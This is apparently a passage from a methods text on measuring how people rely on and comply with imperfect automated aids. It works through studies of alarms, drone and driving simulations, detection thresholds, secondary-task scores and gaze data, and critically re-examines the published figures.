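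### Capacity when the advice is wrong

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, applied this last version separately to correct and wrong advice. In their first experiment, 36 students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were easy to classify and others were difficult. Each student completed 400 trials without an aid, 400 with an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time, and 400 with one that was right half the time. The advice appeared at the same time as the shape, as a small avatar above it, and students received feedback after every trial.

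Capacity, which compares aided with unaided responses, did not differ reliably from 1 when the advice was correct, so even good advice brought no overall gain in speed. When the advice was wrong, capacity fell below 1 on the easy shapes with both aids, but the drop on the difficult shapes was not statistically significant. Comparing wrong with correct advice, rather than aided with unaided responses, showed a larger slowdown on the difficult shapes. Students who answered correctly despite wrong advice from the better aid took 77 milliseconds longer on these shapes than those given correct advice, compared with 50 milliseconds longer on the easy ones.

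In a second experiment with another 36 students, trials with the good aid, the poor aid and no aid came in random order. Wrong advice now reduced capacity regardless of which aid gave it or how difficult the shape was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the students could not form steady expectations about each aid and instead judged each piece of advice as it came.

These results probably understate reliance. Zhang and colleagues dropped four students from the first experiment because they were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not engaging with the task. But someone who guessed would be right about half the time on those trials, while someone who always followed the aid would never be right, so the four may have been the most reliant people in the study. Researchers can tell guessing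 from reliance by looking at trials without an aid. If a person does well alone and badly only after wrong advice, they are paying attention, and excluding them removes the behaviour the study is meant to measure.

Capacity also uses only the times of correct responses. After wrong advice, these come from the trials on which people resisted the advice, so capacity measures how much resisting slowed them down and leaves out the trials on which they gave in. Kneeland and colleagues supplement it with an assessment function, which combines the times of correct responses with the probability of being correct. The plot of correct and wrong answers over time described above serves much the same purpose and is easier to read.

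### Detecting a gradual decline

An aid that slowly becomes less accurate may never produce an error that stands out, so the user has to infer the decline from a pattern of errors. A researcher can measure how much reliability the aid had lost by the time the user reported the decline, instead of how long the user took to notice it.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, estimated this from an earlier experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. In a training phase, usually of 60 trials, they learned the aid's reliability, which was either 75 or 90 per cent. They then completed 100 trials in which its reliability was unchanged or had fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points. The aid's errors were false alarms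 in half the scenarios and misses in the other half. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become less reliable overall.

Tan and colleagues recorded whether each person had pressed the button by trials 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. For each of these points, they fitted a curve that relates the loss to the probability of a report:

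probability of a report = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × loss))

The intercept, a, determines how likely people are to report a decline when there has been none. The slope, b, determines how quickly reports become more likely as the loss grows. The detection threshold, −a ÷ b, is the loss at which a typical participant has a 50 per cent chance of having reported a decline.

| Trials completed | Threshold starting from 75% | Threshold starting from 90% |
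|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The largest loss tested was 10 points, so both thresholds at 20 trials, and the one at 40 trials from 75 per cent, are extrapolations. They show that few participants had reported anything by then, but nobody tested whether an 18-point loss would have led half of them to report it. The difference between the two starting levels was statistically reliable only at 80 and 100 trials.

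By trial 100, then, people seem to have needed a smaller loss to notice a decline from 75 per cent than from 90. Tan and colleagues suggest that experience with a very reliable aid makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance, and more cautious about reporting a decline. The published intercepts support the part about caution. At trial 100 they are −0.788 for 75 per cent and −2.359 for 90 per cent, with slopes of 0.312 and 0.514. Putting those values into the formula gives the chance that a typical participant had reported a decline:

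| Actual loss | Starting from 75% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

A typical participant had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a decline from 75 per cent when nothing had changed. The low threshold of 2.5 points therefore partly reflects a readiness to press the button. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from sensitivity with a measure called d′:

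d′ = z(reports after a real loss) − z(reports after no loss)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For a 5-point loss of accuracy, d′ is about 0.97 when the aid starts at 75 per cent and 1.50 when it starts at 90. People who began with the better aid were therefore better at telling a real decline from no decline, even though their threshold was nearly twice as high. This makes sense if errors occur at random, because the number of errors then varies less by chance with the better aid. Over 100 trials, five extra errors are easier to notice on top of the usual 10 than on top of the usual 25.

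Differences between people make the threshold even harder to interpret. In Tan and colleagues' model, participants' intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.9. When nothing had changed, someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to report a decline from 75 per cent would have a 75 per cent chance of doing so, and a threshold below zero. Someone one standard deviation less inclined than average would have a 6 per cent chance and a threshold of 8.6 points, even though the model gives both people the same slope.

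Tan and colleagues also conclude that people can detect smaller declines when they watch for longer. Much of this follows from counting reports cumulatively, since the share of people who have ever pressed the button can only rise. With a starting level of 75 per cent, the chance that someone had reported a decline when there was none rose from 2 per cent by trial 20 to 31 per cent by trial 100. The threshold fell from 18.2 points to 2.5 over those trials. It would have fallen to 3.5 if only the intercept had changed, so the steeper slope accounts for little of the drop. Designers therefore have reason to be wary of the researchers' advice to lower the threshold with better displays and training, because a display that made users press the button at the slightest doubt would lower it without helping them recognise a decline.

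The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. The model treats each scenario as five observations, but these overlap because a person who has reported by trial 40 has also reported by trials 60, 80 and 100. The model allows for differences between people but not for this overlap. It also combines false alarms and misses, which often affect users differently. A survival analysis of the first report would avoid the overlap by using each scenario once and treating people who never pressed the button as censored at trial 100. The scenarios without a loss would then show how quickly false reports accumulate.

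Even an attentive user needs time to recognise a small decline. Suppose an aid falls from 90 to 85 per cent reliability, and a user who checks every output reports a decline after seeing at least three errors in 20 trials. The user would detect the decline 60 per cent of the time, but would also report one 32 per cent of the time if reliability had stayed at 90 per cent. A user who wants fewer false reports has to watch for longer. The participants in this experiment had to check every output, so a late report is better evidence of how they interpreted the errors than of whether they were looking.

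## Using performance on a secondary task

A user who stops checking an aid has more time for other work, and their score on a secondary task shows how much of that time they use. "Secondary" here means only that the aid doesn't help with the task. For a pilot whose aid monitors the fuel gauge, the secondary task may be flying the plane. The score can also change for reasons unrelated to reliance, such as practice or greater effort.

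### Setting up and scoring the task

The secondary task has to compete for the same attention as checking the aid. Ben has to look at his gauge, so a report that keeps his eyes on a screen interferes with checking much more than a task he can do by ear. A continuous task, such as tracking a target with a joystick, also gives more data than an occasional one. Dixon and colleagues chose tracking partly because the secondary tasks in earlier drone simulations had been too insensitive to determine how false alarms affect reliance. Scores on the task also need room to improve. If Ben has only four reports to write and always finishes them, an alarm can't raise his score.

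One way to test whether two tasks compete is to make one harder and see whether performance on the other gets worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots kept a drifting cursor inside a rectangle while watching a small traffic display for other aircraft. Making the cursor less stable almost doubled tracking error. It also slowed the pilots' responses to traffic conflicts in the first of two experiments, but not reliably in the second.

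The next step is to measure each task alone. Suppose Ben writes 20 reports an hour with no gauge to watch, and 15 when he also watches the gauge without an alarm. Watching the gauge lowers his output by five reports an hour, so an alarm that lets him look less could raise it by at most five.

Participants also need to know how much each task matters, or they will decide for themselves. Dixon and colleagues asked participants to give the tasks equal priority, while Wickens and Colcombe asked for slightly more emphasis on tracking because pilots put flying the aircraft first. Payment should match the instructions. If researchers tell Ben that both tasks matter equally but pay him only for reports, he will probably neglect the gauge with or without an alarm.

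Task priorities can affect the secondary-task score more than the aid does. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack (2025) gave 48 people four flight-like tasks: tracking a target, monitoring a set of scales, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Participants tracked by hand in some conditions. In others, automation did the tracking, either reliably or with failures half the time. The researchers used a story about the weather to set priorities, with tracking first in a storm and all four tasks equal in good weather. After each trial, participants received a score that rewarded switching their gaze between tasks as often as the weather required.

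Task priorities affected performance on the monitoring task more than reliable automation did. Participants averaged 5.37 correct responses when all tasks mattered equally and 4.66 when tracking came first, a difference of 0.71. Reliable automation of the tracking task raised the average from 4.77 to 5.22, a difference of 0.45. Fuel management showed the same pattern. Priorities also changed how closely people watched the automation. When it tracked reliably, people looked at the tracking display about 50 per cent more often in a storm than in good weather.

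Finally, researchers should score only the periods when the aid is silent. An alarm interrupts Ben's writing even if he had been ignoring the gauge, so a score that includes alarms mixes reliance with compliance. They should also leave out the time he needs to get back into his report after an alarm. They should score the unaided group over the same periods, because other parts of the session may be easier or harder.

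The index is then the change from the unaided baseline:

secondary-task gain = score with the aid − score without the aid

For a score that counts errors, the subtraction runs the other way, so that a positive number always means better performance. If Ben writes 19 reports an hour with the alarm, his gain is 19 − 15 = 4. Dividing by the cost of watching gives a figure that is easier to compare between tasks:

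share of the cost removed = (19 − 15) ÷ (20 − 15) = 80 per cent

If nothing else about his work has changed, Ben spends 80 per cent less time on the gauge than he did without the alarm.

### The trade-off between the two tasks

If Ben writes more reports, we still can't tell how well he monitors the gauge. Suppose each look at the gauge takes him one second. Without an alarm, he looks every 4 seconds, which takes a quarter of his time. He could write more reports by looking less often, but he would then find failures later.

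| Time between looks | Average wait before he sees a failure | Reports per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 2 s | 15 |
| 10 s | 5 s | 18 |
| 20 s | 10 s | 19 |
| 60 s | 30 s | 19.7 |

On a graph, these points form a trade-off curve, which psychologists call a performance operating characteristic. In this example, the curve has a simple formula:

reports per hour = 20 × (1 − 1 ÷ (2 × average wait in seconds))

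Ben moves along the curve when he divides the same effort differently. He can reach a point above it if he works faster, and he falls below it if he is tired or idle. Here are three possible results with the alarm, compared with 15 reports and a two-second wait without it.

| Reports per hour | Average wait | Position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10 s | On the curve | He checks less and uses the time for reports |
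| 19 | 2 s | Above the curve | He checks as often but writes faster |
| 15 | 10 s | Below the curve | He checks less but doesn't use the time |

A study should give results for both tasks, because a researcher who counted only reports couldn't tell the first result from the second, and one who measured only the wait couldn't tell the first from the third.

In practice, researchers don't know the formula, so they have to estimate the curve. They can ask people without the aid to favour the gauge in one block, favour the reports in another and treat them equally in a third. These three blocks give only a rough curve, but that is enough to show whether the aided result lies well above or below it.

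*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulation in which pilots tracked a target and released weapons. Tracking error was higher under manual control than under either of two levels of automation. But pilots responded more slowly on a monitoring task under full automation than under partial automation, which left them the final decision to release a weapon. Tracking scores alone would have shown only the benefit of automation over manual control.

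### Tracking a target while watching a gauge

The experiment by Dixon and colleagues is a good example of scoring a secondary task while the alarm is silent. Each of the 32 students completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds. While tracking the target, they used a moving needle and a bar to work out whether the gauge was still within its permitted range. The range changed on every trial, and the gauge left it on half the trials. Failures and false alarms always began between 5 and 12 seconds into a trial, and the researchers scored tracking only up to that point. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

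The table gives the main results. Sensitivity is d′, the measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error during silence | 98 (probably 131) | 131 (probably 98) | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
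| Response time after true alerts | 0.91 s on the same trials | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The report seems to have swapped two of the tracking error figures. It gives 98 with no aid and 131 with the perfect aid. Lower error is better, yet it describes the difference as a possible improvement with the aid (p = 0.07). The figures are worth checking against the version published in *Human Factors* in 2007 before reuse. If the two values are swapped, the secondary-task gain is 33 for the perfect aid, −51 for the miss-prone aid and −112 for the false-alarm-prone aid. With the figures as printed, the gains are −33, −84 and −145.

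The 61-point difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, and the researchers had excluded one person from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking. Including that person would have raised the group's average error and probably narrowed the gap. Someone who tracks very badly may be watching the gauge constantly, which is what the attention argument predicts for an aid that misses failures.

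The report gives no separate response time for failures that the miss-prone aid missed, but the published averages allow an estimate. This aid announced 8 of the 40 failures and missed 32. People took 0.88 seconds on average overall and 0.37 seconds after an alert. If the overall average gives each of the 40 failures equal weight, the average for silent misses is:

(40 × 0.88 − 8 × 0.37) ÷ 32 = 1.01 seconds

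That is about 0.2 seconds slower than the unaided group's 0.82. The estimate depends on the weighting, and would be 1.39 seconds if the overall figure weighted announced and missed failures equally. The overall averages also seem to include something else. The false-alarm-prone aid announced every failure, so its two response times should be the same, but they are 1.91 and 1.69 seconds. The safest conclusion is that people took about a second to respond to silent misses, and that the experiment does not test whether this was slower than without an aid.

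People with the imperfect aid caught 95 per cent of the silent misses, so they weren't relying much on the aid's silence. But their averages were worse than the unaided group's on tracking, sensitivity and estimated response time. If they had simply gone back to watching the gauge as closely as the unaided group, they should have tracked about as well. They would fall below the unaided group on a trade-off graph, so a different division of attention can't fully explain the result. The aid itself may have taken up attention, or the groups of seven and eight people may have differed by chance.

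### Better tracking with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots tracked better when false alarms were more common and misses rarer. Twelve student pilots took part in each of their two experiments. Every ten seconds, a new aircraft appeared on the traffic display, and the pilots had to report any that would come within three miles. In the first experiment, the simple on-off alert gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts among 80 aircraft. In the second, it gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts. Average tracking error was 273.7 in the first experiment and 244.7 in the second (p = 0.05).

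This fits the attention argument, since a pilot whose alert misses fewer conflicts has less reason to watch the traffic display when the alert is silent. But the comparison is weaker evidence than a single experiment with random assignment would provide. There was also no unaided group, so the secondary-task gain, as defined here, can't be calculated for either alert.

The pilots' detection scores raise another doubt. Their sensitivity to conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, far more than the slight improvement in the alert would explain, and Wickens and Colcombe say the gain remains unexplained. If the second group had just relied more on the alert, it should have done better on tracking and worse on unannounced conflicts. A group that does better on both tasks may instead be more skilled or more motivated.

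Response times don't settle the matter, because the paper contradicts itself. Wickens and Colcombe treated a slow response to a conflict that the alert missed as a sign of high reliance. In the second experiment, pilots with the simple alert relied on it more according to the results section, but less according to the discussion.

Even if both experiments are right, their results needn't conflict, because false alarms affect a secondary task in two ways. An aid that gives more false alarms usually misses less, so users can check less during silence. Each alarm also interrupts them. For Ben, the time lost to the gauge is:

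time lost = looks during silence × time per look + alarms × time per alarm

Suppose each look takes one second and each alarm takes six seconds to deal with. The table shows one hour with three different alarms.

| Alarm | Looks during silence | Alarms | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses many failures | 180 | 10 | 240 s |
| Misses few, with some false alarms | 60 | 25 | 210 s |
| Misses few, with many false alarms | 60 | 60 | 420 s |

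Ben relies equally on the second and third alarms, because he looks at the gauge equally rarely when either is silent. But compared with the first alarm, the second leaves him more time for reports and the third leaves him much less. If a researcher scored only the silent periods, both would look better than the first.

The frequency of alerts differed greatly between the two studies. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, the simple alert sounded 58 times per 80 aircraft, up from 46 in the first. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials and the miss-prone aid on 8. Wickens and Colcombe also found signs that alerts interrupted tracking. In their second experiment, which had more false alarms, tracking was slightly worse with spoken alerts than with visual ones (p < 0.10). The first experiment showed no such difference. They warn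 against assuming that their results would hold for systems with much higher rates of false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues measured tracking before any alert in the trial and at least 18 seconds after the previous alert began, so interruption in this simple sense can't explain why it was poor. They suggest that frequent alerts may be disruptive in themselves, and that people may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge an alert when it comes. They doubt the second idea because responses to alerts were slow. But with an alert on nine trials out of ten, looking ahead would have been sensible, and people may still have wanted to check again after the alert, which could explain the slow responses. If so, the poor tracking reflected preparation for the next alert more than distrust of the aid when it was silent.

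### Whether reliance and compliance are independent

An aid's alarms and its silences can differ in reliability, so an ideal user would comply less with the alarms after false alarms and rely less on the silences after misses.

There is fairly good evidence that an aid's misses don't affect users' compliance with its alerts. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, users of the miss-prone aid agreed with every true alert and responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as users of the perfect aid. They had learned that the miss-prone aid's alerts were always right, even though it often stayed silent when it should have alerted them.

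It is less clear whether false alarms affect reliance. Tracking performance in the same experiment suggests that they do. According to Dixon and colleagues, so did eye movements in an earlier drone simulation, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues. But in the harvesting simulation, which Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues also describe in *Understanding reliance on automation*, people who received many false alarms checked less while the system was silent, as an ideal user would.

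Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define it as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. By that definition, a user who checks the gauge during silence, finds nothing wrong and does nothing is still relying on the aid. Whether false alarms affected reliance in the data from Dixon and colleagues therefore depends on the definition used. When the aid was correctly silent, users of the false-alarm-prone aid refrained from reporting a failure on 92 per cent of trials, and users of the perfect aid on 93 per cent. False alarms barely changed what people did during silence, although tracking performance suggests that they changed where people directed their attention. The 92 per cent figure is rough because it comes from only eight silent trials per person.

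The effect of false alarms on compliance also varies. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability, and cites earlier simulator studies in which compliance was similar across different false-alarm rates. If people ignore an aid altogether, researchers can learn little about reliance from how they behave when it is silent.

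Even a clear finding that false alarms affect both responses while misses affect only one wouldn't prove that two separate psychological processes are involved. Users might have a single opinion of the aid, which false alarms damage more because they are easier to notice. Dixon and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out a single process. The practical approach is to measure both responses for each type of error, without assuming that the responses are independent or that the link between them is fixed.

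### Faster responses and missed red lights

The index is harder to interpret when a system takes over an activity, such as steering, because this frees up attention even if the user checks the system constantly. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments that show this difficulty. The participants, mostly students at the University of Southampton, all drove in four conditions, ranging from manual driving to automation of both speed and steering. Whenever a diamond on either side of the road view changed into a triangle, they had to press the matching button within five seconds. The researchers told them that driving came first and that the automation could fail.

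In the first experiment, 24 people drove through 12 sets of traffic lights in each session, nine of which turned red. At two junctions, the automation slowed the car to 11 km/h and then switched off without warning, 12 to 20 metres before a red light. Drivers responded to the triangles significantly faster with full automation than in manual driving, but eight of the 24 ran a red light after a failure. In manual driving, only four ran any red light during the whole session. These results look like a move along the trade-off curve, with better performance on the triangles and worse supervision of the car.

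A third condition shows that a secondary-task score can miss reliance if it includes periods without automation. The automation controlled speed and steering only near junctions. Ten drivers ran at least one red light after it failed, two of them at both junctions, so 12 of the 48 failures ended in a violation. Yet the drivers' responses to the triangles were not significantly faster than in manual driving. They drove manually between junctions, so the session average included long periods with no automation to rely on. Scoring only the responses near junctions would have been a better test, although it would have used far fewer triangles.

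In the second experiment, drivers again responded to the triangles faster with automation, and fastest when it controlled both speed and steering, but without the missed failures seen earlier. When a red stop sign on the screen required them to take over, the 27 drivers braked after an average of 0.87 seconds with full automation and 0.93 seconds in manual driving. These quick responses don't show that drivers were supervising the automation closely, because a stop sign is much harder to overlook than a car that creeps towards a red light. In their written comments, 17 of the 27 said that full automation had made them complacent or distracted.

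Some of the gain in the second experiment may not have come from automation, because drivers had to change gear in the manual baseline but not in the other three conditions. The triangles also appeared on the same screen as the road. De Winter and colleagues chose the triangles to measure workload, and note that they encouraged drivers to keep looking at the road view. Ideally, a task that measures reliance would draw drivers' eyes away from the road view, as Ben's reports draw his eyes away from the gauge.

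Drivers using automation may do better on a secondary task than manual drivers because they no longer have to steer, but also because they may not be checking the system closely. Researchers can separate these effects by adding a group that uses the same automation but has a strong reason to check it, such as a bonus for reporting small deviations. The difference in secondary-task performance between that group and manual drivers estimates how much the automation helps when people still supervise it. Any further improvement among ordinary users is better evidence that they have stopped checking than a simple comparison with manual drivers.

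A driver who ignores difficult triangles and answers only easy ones can have a short average response time, so De Winter and colleagues calculated a second average in which every missed or wrong response counted as five seconds, the longest time allowed. They also removed any triangle for which the software had failed to determine at least one driver's response, which could happen when the triangle overlapped with an emergency.

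### Other reasons for a change in the score

Ben may write more reports with the alarm because he is trying harder. People may work harder because a new device makes them feel watched, or because only the aided group receives a bonus. Both groups should have the same bonus, and researchers can add a block in which they announce that the alarm is off. If Ben still writes 19 reports an hour in that block and finds failures as quickly as the unaided group, he is working harder or has become more skilled. If he goes back to 15, the gain depended on the alarm.

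Practice produces a similar rise. Suppose Ben goes from 15 to 18 reports an hour over a morning with the alarm, while people without it go from 15 to 17. Then only one of his three extra reports can count towards the gain. De Winter and colleagues varied the order of the four conditions between drivers, which spreads the effect of practice evenly across the conditions. This works less well if people carry habits from one condition into the next, for example by continuing to neglect the gauge after the alarm is removed. Using a separate group for each condition avoids that problem but requires more participants.

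A shift in priorities is harder to separate from reliance, because both move people along the same curve. Ben might check the gauge less because he relies on the alarm, or because someone has told him the reports are urgent. The instructions, payments and feedback therefore have to be identical with and without the aid. Researchers should avoid telling only the aided group to concentrate on other work because the automation will handle the monitoring. Asking participants afterwards how they divided their effort also helps. If the aided group says reports mattered more and the unaided group doesn't, the instructions haven't kept priorities equal.

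A secondary-task score can also stay flat when people rely on the aid. Ben may use the time he saves to daydream, or he may already be writing as fast as he can type. The drivers in the experiments by de Winter and colleagues were told to respond to the triangles only if it didn't affect their driving, so some may have ignored them even when they had attention to spare. An endless supply of reports and a payment for each one make unused time less likely, but a flat score is weak evidence that people are checking the aid unless latency or a record of glances supports it.

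Scoring only silent periods removes the time spent on alarms, but interruptions may still have some after-effects. Dixon and colleagues suggest giving every group the same number of attention-grabbing events. The unaided group could hear a tone that carries no information about the gauge as often as the aided group hears an alarm. If the tone also harms the unaided group's writing during later silent periods, part of the aided group's loss comes from the sound rather than from doubt about the aid.

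The secondary task may create the reliance it is meant to measure. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who only had to monitor caught the routine's failures very efficiently. A researcher who gives Ben a stack of reports may therefore be measuring a habit that Ben wouldn't have on a quiet day. To check this, researchers can compare people's latencies with and without the alarm, both when they have reports to write and when they don't. In the earlier example of high workload, the alarm raised latency from 5 to 6 seconds when there was only the gauge to watch, and from 7 to 14 seconds when there were also reports to write.

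Most of the reliance in that example appears only when Ben has the extra work. If he has reports to write every day, that reliance is not an artefact, and the added seven seconds are the figure that matters to the waterworks. If his job is only to watch the pump, one second is the better estimate.

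## Worked example: latency, secondary task and gaze in one experiment

An eye tracker shows directly where a user looks, so it can be used to check both latency and secondary-task scores. Wickens and colleagues collected all three measures in a drone simulation reported in 2005. The measures conflict in several places, so the experiment is good practice in interpreting them together.

### The tasks and the aids

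Thirty-nine student pilots each flew a simulated drone through one practice leg and nine scored legs. Their main task was to fly to a target, circle it and use the drone's camera to answer a question, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, they had to find small camouflaged targets in a three-dimensional view of the ground. This search can serve as the secondary task because the aid didn't help with it. Meanwhile, they watched gauges with moving bars for system failures.

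There were ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds. If the pilot hadn't reported a failure by then, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded, so pilots found out about every failure they missed. Some failures came while the pilot was only flying (low workload) and others while the pilot was inspecting a target with the camera (high workload).

One group had no aid. The other three each had an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a failure. The perfect aid announced all ten failures. The false-alarm-prone aid missed one failure and gave three false alarms, and the miss-prone aid missed three and gave one false alarm. The researchers told pilots whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which type of error to expect, but not how often it would be wrong.

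Wickens and colleagues describe both imperfect aids as 60 per cent reliable, because each made four errors for ten failures. The aids' alerts were correct more often than that. If the false alarms came in addition to the ten failures, 9 of the 12 alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid were genuine, as were 7 of the 8 from the miss-prone aid. A pilot who heard an alert from either aid therefore had good reason to look at the gauges.

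| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low workload** | | | | |
| Camouflaged targets detected | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Gaze on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on the target view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| **High workload** | | | | |
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time to failures | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
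| Time to first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

Under low workload, every group detected all the failures. The gaze figures are approximate, because the published percentages for the four areas of the screen add up to between 104 and 111 in each group. Rescaling them to 100 would not change the order of the groups.

### A shift that the secondary task missed

Pilots with the perfect aid looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots with no aid (p < 0.01) and spent more time looking at the target view. By the attention argument, they should have found more targets, but they found 82 per cent and the unaided group found 89 per cent, a secondary-task gain of −7 percentage points. The target scores alone would have given no sign that these pilots relied on their aid.

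The drop from 89 to 82 per cent may be due to chance, since target detection did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = 0.10). Extra looking time may also have helped little, because the unaided pilots already found nearly nine targets in ten and the rest may have been too well hidden.

Response time can't measure reliance on the perfect aid either. That aid announced every failure, so the 4.8 seconds are how long pilots took to comply with an alert. Of the three measures, only gaze could show how closely they watched the gauges while the aid was silent.

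The model of regular looks gives a rough estimate of how long a silent failure of the perfect aid would have gone unseen. If each look at the gauges took one second, the unaided pilots looked every 7.7 seconds and the pilots with the perfect aid every 17.5 seconds. A silent failure would have gone unseen for 3.8 seconds on average without the aid and 8.8 seconds with it. If each look took two seconds, both delays would double.

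A share of gaze can't by itself predict latency, because many short looks and a few long ones can add up to the same total. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes a more useful measure for this purpose called neglect latency, the time between one look at an area and the next. This interval determines the wait in the model.

### More gaze on the gauges and fewer targets found

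Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than any other group and found the fewest targets, as the attention argument predicts. They looked at the gauges even more than pilots with no aid, although their aid announced seven in ten failures.

The drop in target detection is too large for gaze to explain easily. Compared with the unaided group, these pilots spent 9 per cent less time looking at the target view but found 31 per cent fewer targets. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the target view more than the unaided group and still found fewer targets. Pilots with an imperfect aid may have been thinking about the gauges while looking at the target view. The groups may also have differed in skill.

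The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the groups were small. The published statistics imply that the main analyses included about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group, and Wickens and colleagues don't explain what happened to the others. Several comparisons are also significant only in a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. For example, Wickens and colleagues report p = 0.03 for the difference in gaze on the gauges between the two imperfect aids, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

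*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), which reports a later experiment, offers some support for the result. In it, 65 students used a flight simulation with either no alarm or one of four miss-prone alarms, which signalled between 69 and 94 per cent of critical events. With the least reliable alarm, participants put more visual attention into monitoring, and their relative performance on another task declined.

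However, all four alarms in that experiment improved monitoring. Onnasch and colleagues measured joint performance, which counts an event as detected whether the alarm or the person caught it. In the drone simulation, the same kind of score under high workload was 58 per cent with the miss-prone aid and 92 per cent without an aid. Both studies show that a miss-prone aid can take up attention, but they differ on whether it is still worth having.

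### Splitting the delay after an alert

False alarms had their clearest effect under high workload. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid detected only 42 per cent of failures, although the aid announced nine of the ten in the session. They also took much longer to look at the gauges after an alert than pilots with either of the other aids.

Wickens and colleagues tried to work out how much of the slow response came from looking late and how much from checking the gauges afterwards. Compared with pilots who had the perfect aid, those with the false-alarm-prone aid took about 19 seconds longer to respond and 11.5 seconds longer to look:

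extra response time − extra time to first look = 19 − 11.5 = 7.5 seconds

The researchers interpret the 7.5 seconds as time pilots spent verifying the alert. The unrounded response times give a result closer to 7.0 seconds.

Dividing up a delay this way makes sense only if both averages describe the same events. Subtracting the average time to first look from the average response time within each group is a simple test of this. The difference is 0.3 seconds with the perfect aid, 7.3 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 10.8 with the miss-prone aid. For pilots with no aid, it is −7.5 seconds, which would mean that they typically reported a failure well before they looked at the gauges.

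People can notice movement out of the corner of an eye, so they may occasionally respond without looking directly, but this can't explain an average of this size. The figures for the unaided group therefore can't come from the same trials scored in the same way, which casts doubt on the same subtraction in the other groups.

Subtracting the average time of the first look from the average response time can give a negative result if the response average leaves out failures that nobody reported. Suppose five pilots first look at the gauges after 2, 4, 6, 20 and 28 seconds, and only the three quickest respond, each three seconds after looking. The average first look is at 12 seconds and the average response is at 7, so the difference is −5 seconds, even though every response came after a look.

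That mistake alone can't account for the unaided result. Those pilots detected 92 per cent of failures, after 11.5 seconds on average, and can't have looked later than they responded. Even if they first looked at the remaining 8 per cent only as the 30 seconds ran out, the average first look would be at most:

0.92 × 11.5 + 0.08 × 30 = 13 seconds

The published figure is 19 seconds, so the two averages probably cover different sets of failures or different pilots. The statistics also suggest this, since they imply 33 pilots in the test of first looks and 30 in the test of response times.

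Only the estimate of verification time is unreliable, because it depends on the subtraction. The claim that false alarms delayed the first look rests on the times to first look themselves, which differed significantly between groups (p = 0.004). The first look came after 16 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid, about four times as long as with either of the other aids.

### Silent failures hidden in an average

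The 10.8-second remainder for the miss-prone aid is also suspicious, because it would mean that pilots spent longest verifying alerts from an aid that gave only one false alarm. More likely, the two measurements cover different failures. For pilots with an aid, the time to first look starts at the alert, so it excludes silent failures, while the response times seem to include them.

This matters because only the responses to silent failures measure reliance. Wickens and colleagues give no separate response times for announced and silent failures, but it is possible to see what the average implies. Suppose pilots with the miss-prone aid responded to announced failures as fast as pilots with the perfect aid, and 30 per cent of the failures under high workload were silent. The average response to a silent failure would be:

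(14.8 − 0.7 × 4.8) ÷ 0.3 = 38 seconds

Failures lasted only 30 seconds, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The researchers don't say how many of the silent failures occurred under high workload, or how they scored failures that a pilot never reported.

One possibility fits the published figures well. If 40 per cent of the high-workload failures were silent, and pilots missed all of those but caught every announced one, they would have detected 60 per cent. If each missed failure counted as 30 seconds, the average response time would have been:

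0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 30 = 14.9 seconds

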